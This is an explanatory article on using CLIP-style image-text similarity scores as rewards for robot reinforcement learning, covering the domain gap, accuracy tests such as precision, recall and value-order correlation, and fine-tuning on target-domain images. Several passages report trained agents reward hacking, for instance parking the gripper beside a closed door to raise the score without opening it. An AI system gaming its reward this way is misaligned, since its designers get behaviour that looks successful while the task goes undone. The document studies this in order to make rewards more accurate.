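# Adapting contrastive image-text encoders to a target domain to make language rewards accurate

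## How an image-text encoder produces a reward, and why it goes wrong in a new domain

A contrastive image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks. One turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Developers train the two together so that an image and a sentence describing it get similar vectors. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Comparing the two vectors gives a score for how well an image fits a sentence, and researchers soon began to use that score as a reward for training robots. The better the camera image matches "the drawer is open", the higher the robot's reward. On images from a simulator or a robot's camera, though, the score is often imprecise and sometimes ranks a worse match above a better one. Researchers therefore adapt the encoder by training some part of it further on data from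 the target domain, the particular simulator, robot cell or game in which the robot has to work.

The teaching uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step, an agent (the program that controls the robot arm or the game character) observes its surroundings and chooses an action using its policy, a function that maps observations to actions. It then receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over an episode, usually counting later rewards slightly less.

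The simplest reward is a sparse task reward, which is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. It is hard to get wrong, but an arm that starts out moving at random may never open the drawer, and then every episode returns zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. A dense reward measures progress at every step, for instance by increasing as the gripper gets closer to the handle. Agents learn much faster from a good dense reward, but an engineer must write it by hand for each task, often using exact object positions that are available in a simulator but not from a camera. For some tasks, such as sitting in the lotus position, it isn't obvious what formula to write.

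### The score as a reward

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the program computes a vector for every image and every caption, then scores each image against each caption. This gives an N-by-N table of scores, with the true pairs on the diagonal and mismatches everywhere else. The InfoNCE loss falls when the diagonal scores rise relative to the rest, and the program adjusts the weights of both the image and text networks to lower it.

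The score is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which runs from -1 to 1. To get a reward, the researcher writes one sentence describing the task and scores it against the camera image at each step $t$:

$$r_t = \cos(u, v_t) = \frac{u \cdot v_t}{|u|\,|v_t|}$$

Here $u$ is the text network's vector for the sentence, $v_t$ is the image network's vector for the picture at step $t$, and the bars denote a vector's length. The sentence stays the same, so the program computes its vector only once. Encoding the image is also fast, at about 5 milliseconds per frame according to *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers train on $r_t$ alone. Others add it to the sparse task reward with a small weight $\rho$, giving $r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho\, r_t$, so that the agent gets feedback along the way while the task reward still defines success.

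The method is appealing because one sentence specifies the task, and nobody has to label data or write a reward formula. A reward computed this way, with no training on the target domain, is called a zero-shot reward. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated humanoid prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and trained it with the CLIP score as its only reward. It learned five of the eight tasks they tried (kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits), with a 100% success rate on each. A single human rater judged success, and an episode passed if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The researchers call this protocol very basic and possibly biased. Still, the humanoid learned to do the splits from one sentence, and results like this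 explain why people keep returning to the method.

### The domain gap

CLIP works well on the kind of picture it trained on. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used the cosine score to grade image captions, and in one test it compared true captions with copies in which a single noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" in place of "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time.

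An agent's camera produces images unlike most of those CLIP was trained on. The scene is often a rendering with flat colours, or a fixed view of a table in which the same arm and objects appear in every frame. Success and failure may differ by a few pixels, depending on whether the gripper touches the handle or stops a centimetre short. CLIP's training does little to teach that distinction. The network lowers its loss by telling an image's caption from the others in the batch, and most of those describe something else entirely, so recognising "a robot arm next to a door" is enough.

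Radford and colleagues had already found both weaknesses outside robotics. Without further training, CLIP reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that simple methods classify well, because such images hardly occur in its training data. On images from fixed surveillance cameras, it performed near chance when the task depended on small details.

The humanoid experiments show how much the look of the scene matters. The kneeling policy succeeded in 36% of trials with the simulator's original rendering, 91% with more realistic textures on the robot and background, and 100% with a better camera position as well. The task, sentence and encoder stayed the same. Appearance also mattered in MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car has to climb a hill. Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a successful agent on the default drawing, which is little more than a line and a box.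 After they rendered a car on a textured mountain, agents solved the task every time in most of their settings. In both cases they changed the domain to suit the encoder. That works in a simulator, but a real robot cell can't be re-rendered.

However, realistic textures don't help with fine distinctions. The humanoid never learned to cross its arms, and it put its hands on its hips in only 64% of trials. Both poses look much like plain standing, and the researchers conjecture that CLIP could not distinguish them from it.

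Robot cameras add other problems. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) plotted similarity scores along real manipulation recordings, with an image instead of a sentence as the goal. The scores were sensitive to cropping and to the arm blocking the view. If the reward changes when the arm passes in front of the cup, it partly rewards arm position. *RoboCLIP* (2023), a study of rewards from videos and text, found that the ordinary single-image CLIP gave no useful signal in a simulated kitchen. The paper suggests this may be because a still frame shows which objects are present but not motion or task completion.

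Cosine similarity can in theory range from -1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative value between a CLIP image and a caption, and their values ran from roughly 0 to 0.4. *ReCAST* (2026), a paper on training image generators with such scores, explains that image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, so the angles between them vary little. The narrow range is not a problem by itself, because the score can be multiplied by a constant, as Hessel and colleagues do. But multiplying also enlarges the changes in score that have nothing to do with the task. If opening the drawer moves the score by 0.01 and a shadow or the arm's position moves it by 0.02, the drawer will have the smaller effect whatever the constant.

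### Fuzzy rewards

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how to use such scores when the agent otherwise has only a sparse task reward. It calls zero-shot rewards fuzzy because they are "meaningful in capturing the coarse semantics but inaccurate in characterizing some details", and they miss the details that decide success. It also calls such rewards misaligned. Reward alignment here means adjusting the reward until it characterizes the task more accurately, which in practice means until it ranks states the way the task does. The term is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human values.

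Their two illustrations come from Meta-world, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

The button-pressing illustration uses a recording of an expert and computes the reward for each frame against the sentence "press a button from the top". It plots this reward alongside the distance between the gripper and its goal. An ideal reward would rise as the expert got closer to finishing. The actual reward follows some aspects of the task but does not always follow its progress. An agent trying to maximize it would sometimes get a lower reward for doing the right thing.

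Zhang and colleagues measured the same defect. They took frames from successful simulated episodes at known stages of completion and checked whether the CLIP score rose from each stage to the next. It rose in 13 of 18 cases (72%), even with a correction that penalises similarity to the starting image. Random guessing would get 13 or more of 18 right about one time in twenty, so the score probably carries some signal. That signal is weak for training, and they use it to supplement a hand-written reward.

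Fu and colleagues illustrate the effect of a fuzzy reward with a door-opening task. An expert policy moves the gripper to the handle and pulls the door open. The policy they trained on the encoder's score moves the gripper straight to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle, so the door stays shut. In a window-closing task, the gripper hovers near the window, also without touching it.

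This makes sense because the score grades a picture. A picture of an open door with the gripper beside it has two ingredients, and the gripper is far easier to move than the door. The agent raises its score by moving the gripper, then gets stuck. If, to use invented numbers, the parked position scores 0.27 and the frames on the way to the handle score 0.24, every attempt to approach the handle lowers the reward, and the agent must get past those frames before it can earn more by opening the door. In the experiment, the arm stayed in its corner and had no successful episodes during training, so even a sparse task reward, had the agent been getting one, would have been zero throughout.

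The text of *FuRL* and the caption of the plot disagree on whether the agent also received the task reward. This matters little, since in the paper's results success at door-opening ends at 0% whether the agent trains on the score alone or on the score plus the task reward. The same learning algorithm with only the sparse task reward opened the door in 50% of evaluations, so adding the score hurt on this task.

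How far the example generalises depends on the encoder. These experiments use LIV by default, an image-text model designed for robot control. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with plain CLIP, together with the task reward, door-opening reached 60%, with large differences between runs. The button task stayed at 0% with either encoder. Which task falls into a trap seems to depend on the encoder and would be hard to guess in advance.

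Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger encoders to remove most of the problem. Of the four CLIP models they tried on kneeling, the three smaller ones gave 0% success and the largest gave 100%. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), their plain-language account of the work, adds that preliminary runs with smaller models showed behaviour that looked like reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its reward without doing the task, and that this vanished with bigger models. Fu and colleagues accept that a larger model reduces the fuzziness but think it unlikely to disappear, because a zero-shot reward has had no contact with the task it is used to score. The two groups studied rather different tasks. Kneeling is a pose, visible in the whole outline of the body, so a robot that looks like it is kneeling is kneeling. Opening a door depends on contact at one small spot, so an arm can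 look nearly right without having done anything. Scale has been shown to help with tasks like kneeling, but the case is much weaker for tasks like opening a door.

The domain gap does not explain every wrong reward. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested encoders that they had already fine-tuned on expert play from the games in question. They took matching pairs of recordings and instructions, then reversed the recording, negated the instruction, swapped the order of two sub-tasks or cut one of them off. The similarity stayed high although the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction. For example, an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine can earn a high score just for picking up the tool. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned to collect reward for the easiest part of an instruction, such as moving in some direction, and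 skipped the harder actions that required good timing.

Huang and colleagues call these cases false positives, rewards for behaviour that fails the task, and argue that they do more damage than false negatives, where correct behaviour goes unrewarded. They treat the reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. An estimate that is too high loosens their bound on the policy's shortfall, because the agent has gone the wrong way and has to come back and redo the step, while an estimate that is too low leaves the bound unchanged. The gripper parked beside a closed door is a false positive. Pictures of success may therefore not be enough to repair a reward, and the encoder also needs examples that look like success but are failures.

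### Data for the repair

Researchers repair the reward with in-domain data, that is, images, videos or labels from the target domain. Four kinds are in use:

- **Captioned images** are pictures from the domain, each with a sentence that describes it. In *CLIP feature-based randomized control using images and text for multiple tasks* (2024), fine-tuning CLIP on 100,000 simulator images raised success rates on various robot tasks.
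- **Demonstrations** are recordings of an expert completing the task. In the same simulated kitchen where single-image CLIP failed, *RoboCLIP* got a useful reward from a video encoder by comparing the agent's behaviour with demonstration videos from that kitchen.
- **Success and failure labels** mark whether an image or episode shows the task done, as people did for the real gear-insertion episodes in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023). The failures matter because, as *Video-Language Critic* (2024) points out, a model may otherwise learn to detect the relevant objects and not the completed task.
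- **The agent's own episodes** cost nothing extra to record, and the sparse task reward sorts them into successes and failures. *FuRL* corrects its reward with these while the policy is still training.

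## Testing whether the unadapted reward is accurate enough

Adapting an encoder takes data and often labels, so it makes sense to check first whether the raw score is accurate enough. The checks start with single images and end with a short training run, and a bad reward often fails one that takes little compute.

### Correct and wrong captions

The easiest check needs only still images. It scores each image from the target domain against one true sentence and one false sentence. The true sentence's score minus the false one's should be positive on nearly every image. The false sentence must be wrong in the way that matters for the task. For a drawer task, the pair would be "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is closed", because scoring "the drawer is open" above "a photo of a dog" wouldn't show that the encoder can tell an open drawer from a closed one.

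The gap between CLIP's scores for correct and incorrect captions can be small even on images from outside robotics. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares true captions with altered copies on 22,000 images. With one of the smaller CLIP models, the median score was 0.303 for the true captions and 0.294 for the altered ones. For 43% of the pairs the gap was exactly zero, because CLIP uses only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the alteration came later. Long task descriptions can also exceed this limit, though one-line task sentences never do.

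A gap of 0.009 can still be useful if it is consistent. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, score each image against the goal sentence and also against sentences for other goals, then turn the scores into a probability:

$$p = \frac{\exp(s_{\text{goal}}/\tau)}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_l/\tau)}$$

Here $s_l$ is the score for sentence $l$, the sum runs over all candidate goals, and $\tau$ is a small constant, the temperature, that sets how strongly $p$ responds to differences in score. With two sentences, a temperature of 0.01 and a gap of 0.009, $p$ is 0.71. If a shadow raises both scores by 0.02, $p$ stays at 0.71, even though each raw score rises by more than twice the gap. Comparing sentences therefore removes the part of the noise that affects them all equally. Baumli and colleagues then give a reward of 1 when $p$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$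 and 0 otherwise.

### Precision and recall at a threshold

With a threshold, the encoder becomes a success detector that a person can check against labelled frames. Suppose the drawer is open in 10 of 100 labelled frames, and the threshold flags 12 frames, 8 of them correctly. Precision, the share of flagged frames that are right, is 8/12, or 0.67. Recall, the share of true successes that the threshold catches, is 8/10, or 0.80. The 4 wrongly flagged frames are false positives, and the 2 missed open drawers are false negatives. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that always answers "no" gets 90 of the 100 frames right, close to the threshold's 94.

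Precision also depends on how common success is in the test set. In the example, the threshold wrongly flags 4 of the 90 closed-drawer frames, about 4.4%. An untrained arm might have the drawer open in one frame out of 1,000. At the same error rates, those 1,000 frames produce about 44 false positives and at most one correct flag, so precision drops from 0.67 to about 0.02. Nearly all the rewards the agent gets at the start of training would be wrong.

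Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. *VLAW* (2026), a paper on training robot policies together with a learned simulator, uses a generative model, not a contrastive encoder, to judge from video whether a task succeeded. The model answered "yes" too often, so *VLAW* accepts a success only when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled episodes, this substantially reduced false positives.

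A threshold chosen on one set of recordings may not suit another. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that the raw similarity in RoboCLIP, which compares whole videos, differed by up to a factor of a thousand between successful videos of the same simulated task. The paper rescales the rewards for each task using the spread of scores on three demonstrations. Cosine scores can't vary that much, but their usual level also shifts with the scene and the sentence, so setting the threshold separately for each task is safer.

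### Why false positives cost more than misses

The two kinds of error look symmetric on a fixed set of frames, but they aren't when a policy trains on the reward, because the policy determines which frames come next.

Suppose that all 4 false positives in the example show the gripper resting against a closed drawer. An agent that happens to stop there gets a reward, so training makes it stop there more often, and soon most of its rewards are false. Misses don't reinforce a wrong behavior like this. The agent gets no reward for 2 of the 10 open-drawer frames, but the rewards for the other 8 are enough to learn from. In Baumli and colleagues' design, the episode also ends as soon as the agent gets a reward, so a false positive prevents it from going on to open the drawer.

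*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly flipped a correct reward at a fixed rate, from failure to success in one condition and from success to failure in the other. Performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose, while the agent tolerated false negatives much better. Because the errors were random, the agent could not learn to return to a state that always gave a false reward. An encoder makes the same mistake on the same image every time, so its false positives should do more harm.

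In addition to their theoretical argument, Huang and colleagues trained agents on simulated rewards with errors they had chosen. The comparison agent got a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states but no reward for following instructions, which is equivalent to an instruction reward that misses every success. It still did better than agents whose instruction reward contained false positives. One of the faulty rewards credited later steps of a task before the agent had done the earlier ones, and the agent got stuck in a cycle of useless actions.

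Misses do harm, however, if they cover every way the agent could succeed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies this in language models, using an automatic checker that rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, so its training was only delayed. But if the checker rejects all answers in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there and can't improve. A robot would be in the same position if its arm always hid the drawer from the camera at the moment of success. Recall of 0.80 is fine if the misses are spread over many situations, but if they all come from one starting position out of five, the agent never gets a reward there and may not learn the task from that position.

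### Rank order on expert videos

A dense reward should also rise as the task progresses, which a threshold test doesn't check. To test this, researchers score every frame of an expert video and compute the rank correlation between the scores and the frame order. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) named this measure value-order correlation (VOC) in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. It ranges from -1, when the scores fall throughout, to 1, when they rise throughout.

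Here is an invented example with five frames, whose scores in order of time are 0.241, 0.244, 0.239, 0.246 and 0.243. Ranked from lowest to highest, they come 2nd, 4th, 1st, 5th and 3rd. A perfect reward would have ranked them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The differences $d$ between the two lists are 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 14. Spearman's formula for $n$ frames then gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{5 \times 24} = 0.30$$

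That is weak evidence. Five frames in random order give 0.30 or more about one time in three, so the test needs many longer videos.

Ma and colleagues ran this test on 20 recordings from each of 50 robot datasets. When a sentence specified the goal, LIV put the frames in random order. LIV, which Fu and colleagues also used, had been trained on videos of people to produce this kind of progress score. It did better when the goal was an image, but that only requires an encoder to detect that the frames look more and more like the last one.

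The same effect can inflate VOC when the goal is a sentence. In an expert's video of opening a drawer, the gripper spends much of the video moving towards the drawer. An encoder that responds only to how close the gripper is would get a good VOC on every such video, and an agent trained on it would stop beside the closed drawer. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, rightly says that a high VOC on successful videos supports a claim about ordering, and that finding out whether a reward recognises effects or reversals requires tests that contain them.

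VOC can also be too low for an accurate reward, because it assumes that progress rises with time. Ma and colleagues note that it suits tasks whose frames have a single natural order, which wiping and stirring lack. If an expert drops the cup and picks it up again, a correct reward should fall and recover, but this lowers its VOC. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) therefore computes VOC only on clean successes and separately checks whether the reward drops and rebounds in episodes with retries. Poor videos may also lower VOC. The generative model that Ma and colleagues propose averaged 0.74 on one robot dataset and -0.01 on another, DROID, where they found that many low-scoring recordings had poor camera angles or an arm blocking the view. A low VOC on one's own recordings is thus a reason to check the camera views before concluding that the encoder is inaccurate.

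When labels are available, it is better to replace time with true progress, as Zhang and colleagues did with their simulator frames.

### The same scores on failed episodes

Expert videos contain no failures, so a test set made only of them can't reveal false positives. Scoring failed episodes in the same way shows whether they receive lower rewards than successful ones.

Fu and colleagues scored 50 episodes each from an expert policy, a random policy and a half-trained policy that could move the arm around but never completed the task. The half-trained policy's scores overlapped heavily with the expert's. In some of its episodes, frames scored as high as the expert's moment of success, and sometimes higher. The random policy was little use as a comparison because it mostly jittered near the starting position. Near misses are the failures worth collecting, and they can come from a half-trained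 policy or a person deliberately failing the task.

Recent robotics benchmarks include failed episodes as well as successful ones. *RynnValue* (2026) reports results on 976 episodes, each graded as failed, suboptimal or successful. It uses Kendall's tau, which is the number of episode pairs the reward puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. *Robometer* (2026) tests failure detection on 100 robot episodes, 70 of them failures. One model in that comparison labeled so many episodes as failures that it caught most of the real ones but also rejected many successes. It would have scored very well on a set with only failures, just as a model that always predicts progress scores well on a set with only expert episodes.

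Rocamonde and colleagues summarise goal and non-goal frames in one number, the EPIC distance. For a task that is either done or not done, it comes down to

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is here the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the encoder's scores and labels of 1 for a goal frame and 0 for any other. The distance is 0 only when every goal frame gets the same score and every other frame gets the same lower one. Scores that vary within a group give a larger distance, even if a threshold could separate the groups perfectly. It is about 0.71 when the scores have nothing to do with the labels. Rocamonde and colleagues collected human labels for the humanoid tasks and found that the distance tracked how well a policy did after training on the reward.

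### A short training run

The last check is to train a policy on the reward alone for a while and record true success alongside the reward, as measured by a simulator or by a person watching some episodes. This is the only test in which training pushes the agent toward the reward's mistakes, and it doesn't have to take much compute. Fu and colleagues ran a million steps of their method, which also trains a small part of the reward, in about three hours on one desktop graphics card.

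If the reward rises and true success doesn't, the agent has found false positives. If neither rises, the task may be too hard for the learning algorithm, and repeating the run with a hand-written reward will show whether it is. Baumli and colleagues plotted both curves for all their tasks and found that they rose together, with a steady gap between them because the reward was imperfect. They saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", but an agent might still find an exploit in a longer run.

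Scores on recorded data can't replace this run. As Rocamonde and colleagues moved to larger CLIP models, the EPIC distance on the kneeling task improved smoothly, but success jumped from 0% with the second-largest model to 100% with the largest. Someone who saw only the distances would have known that the largest model was better, but not that it would succeed where the second-largest failed.

### The case for leaving the encoder alone

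Two groups have found that larger encoders give better zero-shot rewards. Baumli and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents with rewards from frozen encoders, without using true rewards in training. They worked in two environments, a simulated home that an agent explores in first person and an emulated Android phone on which it has to open apps. In the simulated home, they compared models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The larger ones had higher precision at a given recall, and agents trained on them earned higher true rewards on held-out test goals. The tasks in the home included lifting an object and placing it next to another, so the result isn't limited to poses.

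The kneeling result of Rocamonde and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but it rests on one task and two training runs per model. The smallest model was OpenAI's original, while the other three came from a later project that used a different dataset, so the models differed in more than size.

Rewording the sentence may also improve the reward without fine-tuning. In the phone tasks, Baumli and colleagues did better with a description of the finished state, "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", than with the command "Open [TASK]". They suggest that captions in CLIP's training data seldom contain verbs like "open". Fu and colleagues found that their method learned faster with a more detailed instruction, such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer", than with "Open a drawer".

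Rocamonde and colleagues add a second sentence that describes the scene in its neutral state, for instance "a humanoid robot" next to "a humanoid robot kneeling". With $g$ and $b$ as the vectors of the goal and neutral sentences and $s$ as the image vector, all of length 1, their reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_L\, s$ is the point closest to $s$ on the line $L$ through $b$ and $g$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the rest of the image vector to discard. With $\alpha = 0$ the formula is the cosine score. Larger values remove more of what doesn't distinguish the goal from the neutral state. Removing it lowered the EPIC distance for all four encoder sizes, and most for the small ones.

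The strongest evidence against the unadapted reward comes from Fu and colleagues. They reproduced the reward of Rocamonde and colleagues, with and without the neutral sentence, on ten Meta-world tasks for a robot arm. Both versions scored 0% on every task over five training runs, so none of the 100 runs produced a policy that could do its task. One of the tasks was closing a drawer, which the same learning algorithm managed every time with only the sparse task reward.

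The experiments differ in several ways, so the results may not contradict each other. Fu and colleagues name LIV as the encoder for these experiments, and they tested CLIP only in combination with the task reward. Their CLIP was OpenAI's 2021 release, while the model that taught the humanoid to kneel is a later, much larger one. Even so, adding their CLIP score to the task reward raised average success only from 37% to 38%.

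The tasks were also harder to specify in a sentence. "Reach a goal position" and "Push the puck to a goal" leave out where the goal is, and no encoder can infer it from those words. No method in the comparison, including the repaired reward, solved two other tasks, inserting a peg and picking and placing a puck, so failure on them is little evidence about the score. Rocamonde and colleagues had changed the humanoid's textures and camera to suit CLIP, while Fu and colleagues used the benchmark's standard scenes. How the reward is computed may matter too. The raw cosine includes every disturbance from the arm and the lighting, whereas Baumli and colleagues compare across sentences, which cancels part of it. Nobody in these studies tried that on Meta-world.

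Tests from 2026 don't settle whether the unadapted reward is accurate enough. *CoRe* (2026) outperforms the plain CLIP score on all five tasks it compares them on with a real robot arm. On *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark that includes failed and recovered episodes as well as expert ones, LIV without adaptation scores zero on 11 of 13 tasks. Some newer models built for judging robot videos did hardly better, so the difficulty of the benchmark explains part of that result. However, LIV dates from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues used one of the smaller CLIP models in their 2026 benchmark. Much of the recent work on zero-shot rewards has moved to generative models that process a whole video. *TOPReward* (2026) computes its reward from the probabilities such a model assigns to its next words. It needs no reward training and is competitive with a purpose-trained reward model on measures that include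 VOC. These results leave open whether a very large contrastive encoder would manage tasks that depend on contact.

For now, using the unadapted encoder is reasonable when success is visible across much of the image, as in a pose or an open app, and a short training run confirms that the reward works. For a task like door-opening, the raw score should be presumed too inaccurate until tests show otherwise.

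### Using an imperfect reward anyway

A reward that fails these tests may still be useful for pretraining. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) plotted the scores of three image-text and video-text models, including CLIP, along expert episodes and found them too noisy to optimise for a task. Their method, LAMP, therefore uses such scores only to pretrain the agent on a wide variety of instructions, then trains it on the real task with a scripted reward.

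The scores come from R3M, a model whose developers trained it on first-person videos of people with written descriptions. It takes the first frame, the current frame and a sentence, and estimates how well the sentence explains the change. In each practice episode, the program picks a sentence from a list that ChatGPT helped to write, and it randomises the objects and textures in the scene. The reward is a weighted sum:

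$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{novelty}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{language}}$$

The novelty term, which rewards the agent for reaching states it predicts poorly, has weight $\alpha = 0.9$, so the language score gets a weight of only 0.1. This limits the damage a false positive can do in this stage. The sentence also changes from episode to episode, and the scripted reward can later correct bad behavior the agent has learned.

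On robot-arm tasks in the RLBench simulator, agents with this pretraining learned faster than agents starting from scratch, and matched or beat agents pretrained on novelty alone. The results are learning curves over three runs per task, with no summary figure. How much the language contributes is less clear than the main result suggests, because without the novelty term, sentences from Shakespeare worked about as well as relevant instructions. Relevant instructions did better only when the novelty term was included. Replacing R3M with a CLIP-based score also worked reasonably well on the one task tested. The method still needs a scripted reward for every final task, which here used the simulator's exact object positions, although avoiding scripted rewards was much of the appeal of a language reward.

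*Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards* (Wang, Fang and Hager, 2024) instead trains a competent policy first, then uses an imperfect reward to adapt it to a domain that looks different. The method, PRFT, doesn't use an image-text encoder. In the source domain, where true rewards are available, it trains the policy together with a network that predicts the reward from the image and the action. It then freezes the predictor and continues training the policy in the target domain on predicted rewards alone.

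A comparison in a walking task gives a reason why this can work. For the same underlying states, predictions had larger errors in the new domain, but part of the change was roughly a rescaling, $\hat r = k r + b$ with $k$ positive. Such a rescaling doesn't change which policy is best, at least when all episodes have the same length. The fuzzy rewards from image-text encoders have a worse defect, since they rank a stationary gripper above one reaching for the handle, and rescaling by a positive $k$ can't correct that order.

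Wang and colleagues tested PRFT on six simulated control tasks with moving video in the background, each in an easy and a hard version. It had the highest average score in 10 of the 12 cases, but its effect varied widely. In the hard version, the score for balancing a pole on a cart rose from 303 to 860, while the score for walker run fell from 171 to 154. On a real robot arm that had to reach a red disc after training in simulation, success rose from 13 to 17 of 25 episodes (52% to 68%), a difference that could easily be luck.

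Fine-tuning made the policy worse on walker run, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the prediction error there was too large. They leave open how to detect such cases. In a target domain with no true reward, the practical way is to label some frames or episodes by hand, including failures, and compare the predicted rewards with those labels before training the policy on any predictions.

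## Fine-tuning on captioned images from the target domain

The simplest way to fix an inaccurate score is to fine-tune CLIP on images from the target domain, continuing its original training from the weights OpenAI published. A researcher collects images from the simulator or robot cell, gives each one an accurate caption, and trains the encoder on these pairs. This changes the vectors that go into the reward formula but not the formula itself.

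### The loss and a batch of three

For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, so that $s_{ii}$ is the score of a true pair. The InfoNCE loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\kappa s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\kappa s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\kappa s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\kappa s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of the $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$. The logit scale $\kappa$ multiplies every score before the exponential and is the inverse of the temperature $\tau$ in Baumli and colleagues' reward. CLIP's training adjusts $\kappa$ along with the weights, but Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable without a limit.

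Here is an invented batch of three before fine-tuning:

| | "the drawer is open" | "the drawer is closed" | "the arm is holding the cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of an open drawer | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Image of a closed drawer | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Image of the arm with the cup | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

At a logit scale of 100, the first image gives its own caption the probability

$$\frac{e^{25}}{e^{25}+e^{24}+e^{24}} = \frac{1}{1+2e^{-1}} = 0.58$$

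All six fractions in this table are equal, so the loss is $-\ln 0.58$, or about 0.55. Random guessing would give 1.10. If fine-tuning raises the similarity of the true pairs to 0.29 and leaves the others at 0.24, each fraction becomes $1/(1+2e^{-5}) = 0.99$ and the loss falls to 0.013. Further training would then change the encoders very little, although the similarities of true and false captions differ by only 0.05.

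Larger batches require a wider gap between the true pair and the wrong captions to reach the same probability. With 63 wrong captions at 0.24, a true pair at 0.29 gets a probability of only 0.70, and it needs a gap of about 0.09 to reach 0.99. In the batches of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, the gap would have to be about 0.15. Fine-tuning on a single graphics card with small batches should therefore produce smaller gaps.

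A low loss also doesn't show that the encoder can make the distinction that matters. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) fine-tunes a strong pretrained encoder on detailed photo captions, in batches of 128. Most of the wrong captions in a batch were easy to reject, so the loss fell below 0.00001 within tens of steps, long before the encoder could tell nearly identical captions apart.

### Setting the threshold afterwards

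The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 0.3 to all nine scores in the table leaves every probability and the loss unchanged. But the shift can change a reward that is 1 whenever the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Before the shift, a threshold of 0.265 separates 0.29 from 0.24. Afterwards, all nine scores exceed it, including those of mismatched pairs. Training does not fix the overall level of the scores, so a threshold that worked before fine-tuning, or for another model, may be useless.

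The threshold therefore has to come from labelled images that the encoder did not train on. Holding out whole episodes is best, because neighbouring frames in an episode are nearly identical. After each fine-tuning run, the researcher scores the held-out images against the goal sentence, tries a range of thresholds and keeps the lowest one whose precision is high enough.

A reward compares images against a fixed sentence, and only the second fraction of the loss makes that comparison. A useful batch contains some images for which a sentence is true and others for which it is false, such as images of the same drawer open and closed, taken from the same camera. If the other images show unrelated scenes, the encoder can lower the loss just by recognising the scene.

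### A thousand pairs from a simulator

Di Palo, Byravan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Agent with Foundation Models*, tested how little data this fine-tuning takes. They used a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red, a green and a blue object in a basket. Unadapted CLIP gave right and wrong captions scores too similar for any threshold to separate them.

A program generated the captions from the objects' positions in the simulator, using two templates, "The robot is grasping X" and "The X is on top of Y". Three objects gave nine possible captions. The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on datasets of different sizes and measured precision and recall at a threshold of 0.8, which worked best after fine-tuning. About 1,000 image-caption pairs were enough. Precision and recall both rose roughly with the logarithm of the dataset size, so going from 100 to 1,000 pairs helps about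 as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

That number is encouraging, since CLIP needed 400 million pairs, but it comes from a very small problem. A thousand images spread over nine captions is about 110 images per caption, all showing the same three coloured objects from fixed cameras. A kitchen with dozens of objects would probably need more. The threshold of 0.8 also applies only to this model. Hessel and colleagues saw scores between 0 and 0.4 with unadapted CLIP, so fine-tuning must have changed the scores a lot. The loss above does not require such a large change, and Di Palo and colleagues don't state which loss, batch size or logit scale they used.

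They prefer high precision to high recall because of how their agent learns. A language model splits the task into steps such as "The robot is grasping the red object". After each episode, CLIP scores the images against these steps. If a score exceeds the threshold, the program stores the episode up to that moment, and the policy learns by copying the stored episodes. A false positive therefore adds a failed attempt to the examples the policy copies, while a miss only means the agent needs more episodes.

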